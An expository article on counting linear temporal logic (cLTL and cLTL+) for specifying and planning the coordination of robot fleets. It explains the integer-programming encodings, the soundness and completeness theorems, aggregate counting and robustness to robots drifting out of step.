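# Necmiye Ozay's counting temporal logic for coordinating many robots

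## The coordination problem and the two counting logics

Counting linear temporal logic (cLTL) and its extension cLTL+ are formal languages for specifying how a group of robots should behave. A specification in either language states how many robots must do something and when, but not which ones. Yunus Emre Sahin, Petter Nilsson and Necmiye Ozay introduced both languages in 2017, while all three were at the University of Michigan, together with a method that computes a path for each robot by solving an integer program. Sahin also wrote his doctoral thesis at Michigan on the subject.

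Many group tasks are like this. A warehouse manager may not care which robots are at the loading dock, as long as there are always at least two and never more than five, because a sixth would get in the way.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for requirements that unfold over time, has no way to count. Its basic statements are true or false, so a specification for several robots needs a separate statement for each one, such as "robot 1 is at the dock" and "robot 2 is at the dock." For three robots, "at least two robots are at the dock" has to be written as "robots 1 and 2, or robots 1 and 3, or robots 2 and 3, are at the dock." With ten robots, the list has 45 pairs, and "at least five" in a group of a hundred requires 75,287,520 sets of five.

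The list means the same thing, so for any fixed number of robots, LTL can express everything the counting logics can, though at enormous length. Counting formulas are shorter, and they make it clear that the robots are interchangeable. A planner can exploit this fact, which the long list obscures.

### Where the counting idea came from

Nilsson and Ozay first worked on counting with household appliances in mind, in *Control Synthesis for Large Collections of Systems with Mode-Counting Constraints* (2016). An air conditioner, water heater or refrigerator keeps its temperature within a band by switching on and off, and the owner hardly cares when it switches as long as the temperature stays in that band. An electricity company could therefore shape demand by choosing when appliances in thousands of homes switch, provided that the number drawing power at any moment stays below a limit. This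 limit is a mode-counting constraint, where the modes are on and off. The amount of computation the 2016 method needs does not depend on the number of appliances.

Nilsson and Ozay (2017), in *Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints*, the extended version, explain that the appliances' individual identities don't matter because of two symmetries. First, all the appliances obey (nearly) the same dynamics, so any two in the same state have the same options. Second, the constraint depends only on how many appliances are in some set of states and modes, so swapping two of them leaves the total unchanged. It is therefore enough to track how many appliances are in each temperature bin and how many move from one bin to another at each step. Using this method, they computed schedules for a collection whose joint state has 10,000 dimensions and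 whose modes combine in 2^10,000 ways. If the collection contains several distinct kinds of appliance, each kind needs its own model, and the computation required grows linearly with the number of kinds.

These constraints must hold at every moment, so they can express limits but not tasks in which something must happen eventually, in a certain order, or repeatedly. In *Provably-correct coordination of large collections of agents with counting temporal logic constraints* (April 2017), Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay set out to fill this gap by putting counting statements inside temporal logic. The resulting logic, cLTL, was still for identical robots.

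The larger logic followed in December of the same year, in Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay's *Synchronous and Asynchronous Multi-Agent Coordination With cLTL+ Constraints*. That paper allowed the robots to differ from one another and considered what happens when they fall out of sync. In 2018, *Multi-Agent Coordination Subject to Counting Constraints*, by Sahin, Ozay and Tripakis, added a hierarchical method that first makes a coarse plan on a simplified map and then works out movements without collisions. The fullest account of both logics is *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, which Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay posted as a preprint in October 2018 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2020.

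Sahin's thesis, *Coordination of Multirobot Systems Under Temporal Constraints*, treats the logics as one family and reports that the planning method scales to hundreds of robots. Whether a given task can benefit from this scalability depends first on how the task has to be written.

### Describing a single robot

A transition system models each robot. It consists of a finite set S of states, a relation → that lists the allowed moves between states, a set AP of atomic propositions, and a labelling function L that assigns to each state the propositions true in it. For a warehouse robot, the states might be the cells of a floor plan, with moves between neighbouring cells. One cell carries the label c, for "charging station", and a block of cells carries the label a, for "in region A".

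A path is an infinite sequence of states s₀s₁s₂… in which each step is an allowed move. So that paths can continue forever, every state must have at least one allowed move, which may be staying in place. Replacing each state with its labels gives the path's trace, L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, and whether an LTL formula holds depends only on the trace.

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with four operators about time:

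- ○φ, "next": φ holds at the next step. The traffic light is amber now and will be red at the next change.
- ◇φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step. The kettle will boil sooner or later.
- □φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step. The fire exit stays unlocked.
- φ₁ U φ₂, "until": φ₂ holds now or at some later step, and φ₁ holds at every step before that. The lights stay off until the guests arrive, and the guests do arrive.

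The formula φ₁ U φ₂ requires φ₂ to hold eventually, so a plan that keeps φ₁ true forever without reaching φ₂ does not satisfy it. "Until" and "next" are the only temporal operators LTL needs, since ◇φ is short for True U φ and □φ for ¬◇¬φ.

The operators can be nested. □◇c requires that at every step the robot is at the charging station or will visit it later, so it must visit the station infinitely often. ◇□c requires the robot to reach the station at some point and stay there. ¬a U b requires the robot to stay out of region A until it has visited region B.

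### Describing the group

Both counting logics have two layers. In cLTL+ the inner layer is an ordinary LTL formula φ about one robot. Pairing φ with a whole number m gives a temporal counting proposition [φ, m], which is true at time t if at least m robots satisfy φ at time t. In symbols, [φ, m] holds at t exactly when

#{n : robot n satisfies φ at time t} ≥ m.

The outer layer is again LTL, with counting propositions in place of atomic ones. If μ, μ₁ and μ₂ stand for outer formulas, the grammar is

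μ ::= True | [φ, m] | ¬μ | μ₁ ∧ μ₂ | ○μ | μ₁ U μ₂.

cLTL is the fragment in which the inner formula may only be a single atomic proposition. So [a, 5], "at least five robots are in A now", belongs to both logics, and ◇[a, 5] does too, since there the "eventually" stands outside the brackets. [◇a, 5] belongs to cLTL+ alone.

A rule's meaning depends on whether an operator is inside or outside the brackets. In the earlier example with A and B, for a group of N robots, [¬a U b, N] requires every robot to visit B itself before it enters A. This would suit a decontamination room that each robot has to pass through. The formula ¬[a, 1] U [b, 1] keeps all the robots out of A until any one of them has reached B, after which the others may enter A without visiting B. This would be useful when one robot scouts a passage ahead of the others.

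Sahin and colleagues combine both kinds of requirement in a single task: every robot should repeatedly visit the charging station, and fewer than five robots may be in A until at least two are in B. In cLTL+ this becomes

[□◇c, N] ∧ (¬[a, 5] U [b, 2]).

The left half needs cLTL+ because it concerns what each robot does over its whole run, while cLTL is enough for the right half, which only concerns the number of robots at particular moments. "Until" requires its second condition to hold eventually, so a plan must at some point bring two robots into B at the same time. From then on, the limit on A no longer applies.

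The two-layer form comes from census signal temporal logic. Xu and Julius (2016), in *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis*, give the example of a lobby where, from 10am to 2pm, at least three policemen should be present for at least twenty minutes in every hour. The inner formula describes one policeman's presence, and the outer formula describes how many policemen satisfy it and over what period. Xu and Julius inferred formulas for the behaviour of a group and its subgroups from recorded movements, including those of a soccer team during a match, whereas Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay compute the movements from a given formula.

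Counting robots is also different from counting how often something happens, which is what Lv, Li and colleagues, in *Counting Time Temporal Logic for Multi-Robot Path Planning in Finite Horizons*, do: their formula ◇₅a calls for some robot to be in A at five or more time steps, and one robot can supply all five. (An older logic with almost the same abbreviation, the CLTL that Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, introduced, likewise counts occurrences along a single run.)

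### Upper limits and the negation rule

A counting proposition gives only a lower limit. Upper limits come from negation: "at most five" means "not six or more". The requirement that at least two and at most five robots be in A is therefore

[a, 2] ∧ ¬[a, 6],

and putting □ in front of the whole expression makes it hold at all times, as the warehouse manager wanted for the loading dock.

There is a second way to write an upper limit, by counting the robots that do not satisfy the inner formula. For a group of N robots, a simple rule links the two ways:

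¬[φ, m] = [¬φ, N + 1 − m].

If fewer than m of the N robots satisfy φ, at most m − 1 do, so at least N − (m − 1) do not. With ten robots, ¬[a, 6] allows at most five inside A, so at least five are outside, and the rule gives [¬a, 5]. Nilsson and Ozay had used the same arithmetic for their appliances, writing "at least K are on" as "at most N − K are off".

The rule lets one push every "not" in a specification inwards, past the counting brackets, until only lower limits remain. However, the right-hand side of the rule depends on the size of the group, so it changes whenever a robot joins or leaves, whereas [a, 2] means the same thing for ten robots as for a hundred. Strictly speaking, [¬a, 5] also falls outside cLTL, because ¬a is not an atomic proposition. Giving all the cells outside A their own label fixes this.

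### Three formulas that look alike

By the end of 2017, Sahin and colleagues had identified two limits of their first logic, cLTL. It cannot require at least five robots to visit A without requiring all five to be there at the same instant. It also cannot require each robot to recharge its battery every now and then, which almost any long mission needs. They illustrate the difference with three formulas that use the same symbols in a different order: □◇[a, m], [□◇a, m] and □[◇a, m].

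Suppose there are two robots and m = 2. In one plan, the robots take turns being in A forever, robot 1 at even steps and robot 2 at odd steps. In another plan, robot 1 never leaves A and robot 2 never enters it.

| Formula | What it requires | Robots take turns | Robot 1 stays in, robot 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| □◇[a, 2] | Again and again, two robots are in A at the same moment | Fails | Fails |
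| [□◇a, 2] | Two robots each return to A again and again | Holds | Fails |
| □[◇a, 2] | At every step, two robots are in A or have a visit still to come | Holds | Fails |

When the robots take turns, A never contains more than one robot, so the first formula fails. The second holds because it doesn't require the robots to visit A at the same time.

In a finite group, the first formula implies the second. If at least m robots are in A at infinitely many moments, then some particular set of m robots must be in A together infinitely often, because there are only finitely many ways to pick m robots from the group. The turn-taking plan shows that the second formula does not imply the first.

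The second and third formulas agree for every finite group. If the second holds, m robots each return to A for ever, so at every step those m robots have a visit ahead of them and the third holds. Conversely, suppose the third holds, and consider at each step the set of robots that are in A or will still visit it. Robots can drop out of this set after their last visit, but none can join it. A finite set can shrink only finitely many times, so after some step it stays the same. By the third formula, it still contains at least m robots. However long one waits, each of these has another visit ahead of it, so they all visit A infinitely often and the second formula holds.

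The argument fails with infinitely many robots. Suppose robot 1 visits A only at step 1, robot 2 only at step 2, and so on. At every step, infinitely many robots have yet to visit A, so □[◇a, m] holds for any m, although no robot visits A twice. Real fleets are finite, so the two formulas are interchangeable for planning.

The two plans in the table also show why a cleverer cLTL formula would not have resolved the authors' complaint. Under both plans, exactly one robot is in A at every step. A cLTL formula built from a depends only on that number, so it is either true of both plans or false of both. Yet both robots keep returning to A under one plan, while robot 2 never reaches A under the other. If A contained the charging station, robot 2 would run out of power under that second plan, even though the number of robots in A would be the same as under the first.

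cLTL fails here because it cannot distinguish individual robots, the same loss of identity that made the histogram work for refrigerators. If the robots are identical and the specification stays within cLTL, a planner can track only how many robots are in each state. For a requirement such as [□◇c, N], the planner generally has to track each robot separately, so the amount it tracks grows with the number of robots.

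## Proofs for robots that move in step

For specifications that use all of cLTL+, Sahin and colleagues track every robot. They translate the robots' maps, starting states and specification into an integer linear program (ILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any such values describe a correct plan, so there is nothing to maximise or minimise.

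A central computer plans the paths before the robots set off. Each robot then follows its own path without communicating, so the plan stays the same even if a robot breaks down or a pallet blocks an aisle. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* also assumes that a robot can carry out every move in its transition system, so someone must already have built a controller that reliably drives it from one cell to the next. Finally, the execution must be synchronous, meaning that all robots complete each step at the same time.

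### From paths to 0s and 1s

Take a corridor of three cells in which a robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. Three 0/1 variables describe its position at each step, so (0, 1, 0) means that it is in the middle cell. In general, robot n has a vector wₙ(t) for each step t from 0 to the horizon h, with one entry per state. Two constraints ensure that the vectors trace out a possible path:

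wₙ(t + 1) ≤ A wₙ(t), and the entries of wₙ(t) add up to 1.

The matrix A records the allowed moves. Multiplying it by wₙ(t) gives a vector with a 1 for every state the robot can reach in one step. From the left-hand cell of the corridor, (1, 0, 0), the product is (1, 1, 0), so the single 1 in the next vector must be in one of the first two places. Another constraint fixes the starting state. Robots with different abilities have different matrices.

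Requirements such as "always" concern infinite paths, but the program has to be finite. Sahin and colleagues therefore look for prefix-suffix paths, which have a finite beginning followed by a loop repeated for ever. They add a 0/1 variable z(t) for each step before h, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. It marks the step where the loop begins, through the constraint

wₙ(t) − (1 − z(t)) ≤ wₙ(h) ≤ wₙ(t) + (1 − z(t)),

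which applies to each entry separately. If z(t) = 1, the robot must be in the same state at step h as at step t. If z(t) = 0, the two sides may differ by 1, which is no restriction on entries that can only be 0 or 1. A robot that occupies cells 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 at steps 0 to 4 can loop from step 1 and go on through 2, 3, 3 for ever.

All the robots share the same z(t), so at step h the whole group must return to an earlier arrangement. This can require a long horizon. Three robots patrolling circuits of 4, 5 and 7 steps return to the same arrangement only every 140 steps. With h = 20, the solver would have to find a different plan, perhaps one in which the robots on shorter circuits wait for the others.

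Lv and colleagues use the same kind of state vectors but leave out the loop because, they argue, robots with limited energy can't follow infinite paths. In their finite plans, any "next" statement is false at the last step because no step follows it. For a group that recharges and works indefinitely, the loop allows a finite calculation to guarantee the group's behavior for all future steps.

### From a formula to constraints

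The specification enters the program piece by piece. Every subformula gets a 0/1 variable for each step from 0 to h − 1, which must be 1 exactly when the subformula holds at that step. Subformulas inside the counting brackets need a separate set of variables for each robot. The constraints follow the structure of the formula:

- For an atomic proposition a, the variable equals the sum of the robot's entries for the states labelled a. The sum is 1 if the robot is in one of those states and 0 otherwise.
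- For ¬φ, it is 1 minus the variable for φ.
- For φ₁ ∧ φ₂, it is at most each of the two variables and at least their sum minus 1.
- For ○φ, it equals the variable for φ one step later. After step h − 1, "one step later" means the start of the loop.
- For φ₁ U φ₂, it is 1 if φ₂ holds now, or if φ₁ holds now and the whole "until" formula holds one step later.

On its own, the last rule allows plans that violate an "until" requirement. Suppose a robot must stay out of region A until it visits B, and the solver finds a loop that visits neither. If every "until" variable around the loop is 1, each is justified by the next, so all the equations hold even though the robot never reaches B. Sahin and colleagues prevent this with a second set of variables that covers the loop once, and the variable at the last step can be 1 only if the robot is in B at that step. They took this fix and most of the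 encoding from bounded model checking, which finds faults in hardware and software by searching for faulty runs of limited length.

What they had to add was counting. Let k be the number of robots that satisfy φ at some step, which is just the sum of their 0/1 variables for φ. Let y be the variable for [φ, m]. The constraint is

m − M ≤ k − My < m,

where M is a constant larger than the number of robots. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* requires M to be at least N + 1. With ten robots, m = 5 and M = 11, the value of k − 11y must lie between −6 and 4:

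| Robots satisfying φ | k − 11y if y = 0 | k − 11y if y = 1 | Only possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −7 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −6 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | 1 |

The variable y is 0 for four or fewer robots and 1 for five or more, as the definition of [φ, 5] requires. Upper limits depend on this exactness, because if y could be 0 when five robots were present, ¬[φ, 5] would appear to hold when it did not.

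Outside the brackets, the same rules as before for "not", "and", "next" and "until" apply to the y variables. The last constraint sets the variable for the whole specification to 1 at step 0.

The size of the program is O(hN(|S| + |μ|)), where |S| is the number of states and |μ| is the length of the specification. Collision avoidance adds O(hN²|S|) constraints because it applies to pairs of robots. For 50 robots on 100 cells with a horizon of 20, hN²|S| is 5 million.

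### What the two theorems guarantee

By Theorem 1, the method is sound: if the program has a solution, the paths read off from it satisfy the specification when the robots move in step. In the proof, the movement constraints rule out impossible moves, and the loop constraint extends each finite path to an infinite one. The rules for the logical operators were already known to be correct from bounded model checking, and the counting inequality is correct by the argument above. By induction from the smallest subformulas, each variable therefore has the right value, including the one for the whole specification.

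If the specification doesn't contain ○, the robots don't have to keep to a fixed clock. They can all pause together for any length of time, because repeating an arrangement can't change whether such a formula holds. Sahin and colleagues derive this as a corollary in their 2017 paper. The corollary applies only when the whole fleet stops, as in a fire drill, so it doesn't cover a single robot that gets stuck behind a forklift.

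Theorem 2 is a completeness result. If any paths satisfy the specification in synchronous execution, the program has a solution for some finite horizon h. This is not obvious, because the program considers only paths that eventually repeat, and a group could conceivably need to follow paths that never do.

The proof translates the specification back into ordinary LTL, with its long lists of robot sets, and combines the robots' separate maps into one enormous map whose states are the possible arrangements of the whole group. This gives a standard problem about a single system, where it is known that if any path satisfies an LTL formula, some prefix-suffix path does too. The reason is that a finite system combined with a finite record of progress on the formula has only finitely many configurations, so an infinite path must return to one of them. One can then choose a stretch between two visits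 that meets all the recurring requirements and repeat it for ever.

Solving the problem this way is impractical because "at least 5 of 10" expands into 252 combinations, and ten robots on 100 cells have 100¹⁰ joint states, or a hundred billion billion. The integer program replaces the 252 combinations with one counting inequality per step. With a horizon of 20, it describes the positions with 10 × 100 × 20 = 20,000 variables. These variables can still represent every possible arrangement of the robots, but the solver doesn't have to list the arrangements before it starts.

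### When the solver finds no plan

*Coordination of Multirobot Systems Under Temporal Constraints*, Sahin's thesis, calls the method complete under perfect synchronisation. Theorem 2 supports this but does not specify how large h must be. If the only charging station is twelve moves away, a robot that must visit it can't reach it with h = 10, so the program will have no solution even though the task is easy. Failure at one horizon therefore does not show that the task is impossible.

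The natural response is to try a larger h. Any plan that works for horizon h also works for h + 1, because one can treat the first step of the loop as part of the beginning and start the loop one step later. But if the task is impossible, the search never ends unless one knows when to stop.

Nilsson and Ozay do give a stopping point for their simpler problem, in which limits on numbers must hold at every moment. They show that if a solution exists, there is one whose beginning is no longer than the number of ways to distribute N interchangeable systems among |S| states, which is

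C(|S| + N − 1, N).

If the same distribution of robots over cells occurred twice during the beginning of a plan, one could cut the steps in between, so the beginning never needs more steps than there are distributions. For ten robots on 100 cells, that number is about 43 trillion, and the bound on the length of the loops is a hundred times larger. Searching that far is impractical, so the method is good at proving that a plan works but poor at proving that none exists. A person who gets no plan has to decide whether to allow more steps, relax the specification or give up.

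### Counting robots instead of tracking them

If the robots are identical and the specification is in cLTL, the program can be much smaller. The aggregate encoding, which grew out of Nilsson and Ozay's work on appliances, records how many robots are in each state and how many make each allowed move, a number called a flow.

Suppose six robots are in the three-cell corridor, with four in the first cell, two in the second and none in the third. If one robot moves from the first cell to the second and both robots in the second move to the third, the new counts are 3, 1 and 2. The constraints require that the flows out of a state, including the robots that stay, add up to the number of robots there, and that the flows into a state add up to its number at the next step. To evaluate [a, m], one adds up the counts for the cells in region A and compares the total with m.

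The planner decides which robot goes where only after solving the program. In the corridor, one of the four robots in the first cell has to move, and the planner can pick it at random because the robots are interchangeable. Nilsson and Ozay point out that the planner can simulate all these choices in advance and give each robot its complete path, so here too execution requires no communication.

The loop now has to return only the counts to their earlier values, so individual robots can finish it in different places from where they started. If two robots swap places, each follows the other's path on the next lap, and both are back where they started after two laps. With more robots it may take more laps, but every robot's path eventually repeats. This can shorten the horizon, since the program only has to cover one lap.

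The size of the aggregate encoding is O(h(|→| + |μ|)), where |→| is the number of allowed moves. The number of robots has disappeared. On a 10 × 10 grid where robots can stay or move to any of the four neighbouring cells, there are 100 ways to stay and 360 ways to move, so 460 allowed moves. For a horizon of 20:

| Number of robots | State variables when tracking each robot | Flow variables in the aggregate encoding |
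|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 9,200 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 9,200 |

With 500 robots, each cell holds five on average, so the cells in this example would have to be rooms or sections of a warehouse.

The advantage also depends on how many moves the map allows. If a robot could go from any of the 100 cells to any other in one step, there would be 10,000 allowed moves and 200,000 flow variables. The aggregate encoding would then have fewer variables only for groups of more than 100 robots.

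Solving time can also grow with the number of robots, even if the number of variables stays constant. The variables for individual robots are all 0 or 1, but a flow can be any whole number up to N, so the solver has more values to consider as the group grows. Nilsson and Ozay acknowledge this about their own method and suggest dividing all the starting counts and limits by a common factor, if they have one. For example, if 300 robots start at one dock and 200 at another, and the aisle between them has a limit of 100, one can plan for three robots, two robots and a limit of one, then send a convoy of 100 along each path.

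The aggregate encoding in the 2018 preprint of *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* needs a correction before it is implemented. Inequality 17 requires the count to be at most m + My, but the definition requires fewer than m when y = 0. As written, the inequality allows y = 0 when exactly m robots are present. The warehouse rule ¬[a, 6], "at most five robots at the dock", would then allow a sixth, and the guarantee of soundness would fail. Replacing m with m − 1 in the inequality fixes this.

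The other detail is in the loop constraint, which still allows a difference of only 1 at steps where the loop does not begin. That was enough for 0/1 variables. With counts, if 100 robots start in one cell, at least 99 would have to be there again at step h. This can't produce a wrong plan, but it would rule out many good ones. The constraint should allow a difference of N instead.

### What the smaller program cannot do

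The aggregate encoding cannot handle tasks tied to individual robots, such as the recharging rule [□◇c, N], and it cannot produce plans that are robust to delays.

It also assumes that all the robots have the same map. Drones and wheeled robots need separate counts, because a drone can cross a shelf that blocks a wheeled robot. Nilsson and Ozay's version can also set limits for a particular class of robot, such as "no more than three drones in the loading bay". This works well for a few large classes. If every robot is different, each class has one member, and counting no longer reduces the computation.

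For such groups, we have to go back to tracking each robot, and that version of the method is more flexible. In 2017 Sahin and colleagues named two possible extensions, and *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* works out both. One replaces the finite map with equations for continuous motion, so a robot can be at any point in a region instead of in one of a fixed list of cells. The program then uses both whole-number and continuous variables.

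The other lets a counting proposition refer to a named subgroup. The proposition [φ, S, m], where S now stands for a set of robots, means that at least m robots in S satisfy φ. If only some robots carry cameras, one can require at least two of those to be at an accident site and leave the rest free to go elsewhere. The program changes only slightly, with the sum in the counting inequality running over the robots in S instead of the whole group.

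## Proofs for robots that drift out of step

A plan that is correct for robots moving in step can fail if one robot is a single step late. In 2017, Sahin and colleagues planned an emergency response for ten robots on a grid of 100 cells. At least five robots had to gather in region C repeatedly, and no more than two could be on a fragile bridge at once. In the solver's plan, enough robots were in C only at step 14, and at step 13 one robot drove onto the bridge just as another drove off. The others may leave C before a late robot arrives, and three robots end up on the bridge if the one leaving it is slow.

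Handovers are also vulnerable to delays. Suppose that at least one robot must always guard a door, and that robot 1 does so at step 0 and robot 2 from step 1 onwards. If robot 2 is late, nobody guards the door, because robot 1 can't detect that robot 2 hasn't arrived. Sahin and colleagues use a similar pair of paths in their 2018 paper on hierarchical planning.

### Measuring the drift

A late robot still visits the cells on its path in the right order. Sahin and colleagues give each robot n a local counter kₙ(t), the number of steps the robot has completed by clock tick t. The counter starts at 0 and at each tick either stays the same or goes up by 1. It must also keep growing forever, which allows delays but rules out permanent breakdowns.

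Here are the counters of three robots over six ticks:

| Clock tick | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Largest gap | Anchor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The asynchrony bound τ is the largest gap between two counters that the plan has to tolerate. These six ticks satisfy a bound of τ = 2 but not τ = 1, because at tick 2 robot 1 is two steps ahead of robot 3. Only the gaps between robots matter, and they don't change if the whole fleet stops for an hour.

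The anchor time is the counter of the slowest robot. When it equals T, at least one robot is at step T of its path and all the others are between steps T and T + τ. In the table, the anchor time stays at 0 for three ticks because robot 3 hasn't moved.

A set of paths τ-robustly satisfies a specification at anchor time T if the specification holds at every tick with that anchor time, in every execution that respects the bound τ. For the plan as a whole, T is 0. A plan that is robust for τ = 3 is also robust for 2, 1 and 0. The case τ = 0 is the synchronous case.

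Someone has to supply a finite value for τ. Without that bound, robot 2 could reach a meeting point after robot 1 has stopped waiting, however long robot 1 waits. In 2017 Sahin and colleagues concluded that tasks that need several robots at the same time are impossible if there is neither a bound nor communication during the run. This is slightly too strong, since two robots that drive to the same place and stay there forever will meet however slow they are. But a robot can't stay forever if it also has to recharge or be somewhere else later.

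Robust specifications also can't use the operator ○, "next", inside the counting brackets. Suppose a robot is one move from the charging station and gets stuck for a tick. The next cell on its path is the station, but at the next tick the robot is still where it was, so "at the station next" could be true or false. Without ○ the ambiguity disappears, because repeating a state doesn't change whether an "always", "eventually" or "until" formula holds. Outside the brackets ○ is still allowed, but it refers to the anchor time, so ○μ holds if μ holds once the slowest robot has completed one more step.

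### Counting only the robots that stay

The change to the integer program is small. Let zₙ(t) be the 0/1 variable that records whether robot n satisfies φ at step t of its path. The robust program adds a variable

rₙ(t) = zₙ(t) ∧ zₙ(t + 1) ∧ … ∧ zₙ(t + τ),

which is 1 only if the robot satisfies φ for τ + 1 consecutive steps. The counting inequality for [φ, m] then adds up the r variables instead of the z variables. Near the end of the plan the window runs past the horizon h, so the program continues it with states copied from the loop.

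A robot that satisfies φ at every step from t to t + τ counts whichever of those steps it has reached. When Sahin and colleagues solved the emergency example again with τ = 2, the required number of robots stayed in region A from step 14 to step 16 and in region C from step 30 to step 32. Each stay covers three steps, so even in the worst case all of the required robots are there together at some moment.

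With τ = 2, each robot is 0, 1 or 2 steps ahead of the anchor time, and at least one is 0 steps ahead. Ten robots can therefore be in 3¹⁰ − 2¹⁰ = 58,025 combinations of positions at any one anchor time. The program doesn't have to list them, because a count is a sum with one term per robot, so one can work out the worst case for each robot separately and add up the results.

Upper limits need more care, because three robots could still be on the bridge at once even when the plan doesn't guarantee it. The program therefore first uses the negation rule to turn every upper limit into a lower one. With ten robots, ¬[b, 3] ("at most two on the bridge") becomes [¬b, 8] ("at least eight off the bridge"). The original plan then fails for τ = 1, because between steps 12 and 13 one robot leaves the bridge, one enters it and a third stays on it, so only seven robots are off the bridge at both steps.

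Requirements that don't involve timing between robots are no harder to meet when the plan must be robust. If a robot visits a charging station infinitely often, □◇f is true at every step of its path, and a delay can't change that. In the robust plan, robots still stop at the charging station for as little as one step.

For m = 1 the rule is too strict, and *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* treats this case separately. Suppose all the robots are in A at step 7 and they all leave at step 8, with τ = 1. No robot stays for two steps, so every r variable is 0. But while the anchor time is 7, the slowest robot is still at step 7 and in A, so [a, 1] holds. The program should accept [φ, 1] if one robot satisfies φ throughout the window, or if all robots satisfy it at the start of the window. This argument fails for m = 2 because one robot may lag behind while all the others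 have left. The 2017 program had no exception for m = 1, so it rejected some robust plans.

### Robust plans that the program misses

A similar problem arises with "or". *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* has an example, Example 3, in which neither [φ₁, 2] nor [φ₂, 2] is robust, but their disjunction, [φ₁, 2] ∨ [φ₂, 2], is. The same thing happens if three robots move between a north room (φ₁) and a south room (φ₂) with τ = 1:

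| | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | North | South |
| Robot 2 | South | North |
| Robot 3 | North | South |

If all three robots are at step 4, only one is in the south room, so [φ₂, 2] fails. If robot 2 is still at step 4 while the others have reached step 5, the north room is empty and [φ₁, 2] fails. But every robot is always in one of the two rooms, so at least two of the three must share a room. The disjunction therefore holds whichever robots are late.

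The ordinary rule for "or" misses this, because it needs one of the two alternatives to be robust by itself. To catch it, a modified rule can add a further alternative, which for two counting propositions is

[φ₁ ∨ φ₂, m₁ + m₂ − 1].

If fewer than m₁ robots satisfy φ₁ and fewer than m₂ satisfy φ₂, then at most m₁ + m₂ − 2 robots satisfy at least one of them. So if m₁ + m₂ − 1 robots satisfy at least one, then at least one of the two counts reaches its target. In the example, that threshold is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. All three robots are in one room or the other at both steps, so the program now accepts the plan.

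Theorem 3 shows that the robust method is sound, so any paths it returns τ-robustly satisfy the specification. Theorem 4 shows that it is also complete, but only for specifications of a restricted form whose propositions are mutually exclusive, meaning no robot can satisfy two at once. Two rooms that don't overlap meet this condition. If they did overlap, robot 1 could park in the overlap while robot 2 moved back and forth between the rooms. Both robots would always be in the same room, so the disjunction would be robust, but the extra alternative would need three robots instead of the two available.

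The 2017 proof also shows where the method can miss plans that work. The proof is exact for "and" and the outer "next", but for "or", "until" and its dual "release", Sahin and colleagues proved only soundness, so some robust plans may be rejected. This can happen with "eventually", which is a kind of "until". Let τ = 1, and suppose two robots have to meet in A at some point. Robot 1 is in A at steps 4, 5 and 6, and robot 2 only at step 5. When robot 2 gets there, robot 1 is at most one step ahead or behind, so it is also in A and they always meet. But the program requires one fixed step from which both robots stay in A for two steps, and robot 2 stays for only one. The solver can extend robot 2's visit if the robot is able to wait, but may find no plan if the map doesn't allow waiting.

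In the conclusion of that paper, Sahin and colleagues conjectured that "slightly more complicated encodings" would make the asynchronous method complete. Theorem 4 settles this for only some specifications. For the others, a user who gets no robust plan can't tell whether one exists, even after trying every horizon. I expect this to matter less in practice than soundness does, because a missed plan loses time or efficiency, while a wrong one could put three robots on the bridge.

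### Why the aggregate encoding drops out

The robust count depends on whether the same robot satisfies φ for τ + 1 steps in a row, which the aggregate encoding can't show because it contains only totals. Suppose A is a single cell with two robots in it, and at each move one robot stays, one leaves and another arrives. Over three steps, one robot may have stayed the whole time, or two different robots may each have stayed for one move. The totals are the same in both cases, but with τ = 2 only the first case has a robot that counts.

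So the version of the method whose size doesn't depend on the number of robots works only if the robots keep in step. A large fleet that may drift has to use the encoding that tracks each robot. According to Sahin and colleagues, making that encoding robust to drift adds O(N(h + |S|)τ) variables and O(N²h|S|τ) constraints. Doubling the tolerated delay τ doubles both bounds, and doubling the number of robots N quadruples the bound on added constraints.

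### Planning on a smaller map

The hierarchical method of 2018 avoids much of this computation because the integer program computes only the coarse plan, on a simplified map. Specifications can't use "next", because a move between regions can take any number of small steps.

To build the smaller map, the method merges two cells if they have the same labels and a robot can travel from each to the other without leaving cells with those labels. The open floor of a warehouse might have 800 cells and become a single state. If a wall divides the floor in two, it becomes two states. In the worst case, no cells merge and the map stays the same size.

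The integer program then finds a plan on this smaller map. It ignores collisions, since a merged state can hold many robots, but it never assigns more robots to a state than the state has cells. The plan also has to be robust for τ = 1, even if the robots will move in perfect step, because when ten robots go from the floor to the dock, some cross the boundary first and are one region ahead of the rest for a while.

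Next, the method turns each step of the coarse plan into a path-planning problem on the full map. Every robot must get from its current region to the next one within a fixed number of small steps, without going back once it has crossed. No two robots may occupy the same cell or swap places. In the last of these problems, the robots must return to the cells where the loop began.

Sometimes the robots can't complete a step of the coarse plan, for example because six of them may not fit through a narrow door in the time allowed. The method then returns to the previous step and tries different end positions. If that doesn't help, it adds a constraint that rules out the coarse plan and runs the integer program again. Ruling out plans one by one is slow, so the method also checks each coarse step in isolation, with the robots free to start anywhere in their regions. If a step is impossible even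 then, the method bans it from all future plans.

There are only finitely many coarse plans of a given length, so the search always ends. The paths it returns are correct and free of collisions when the robots move in step. As with the basic program, failure to find a plan doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

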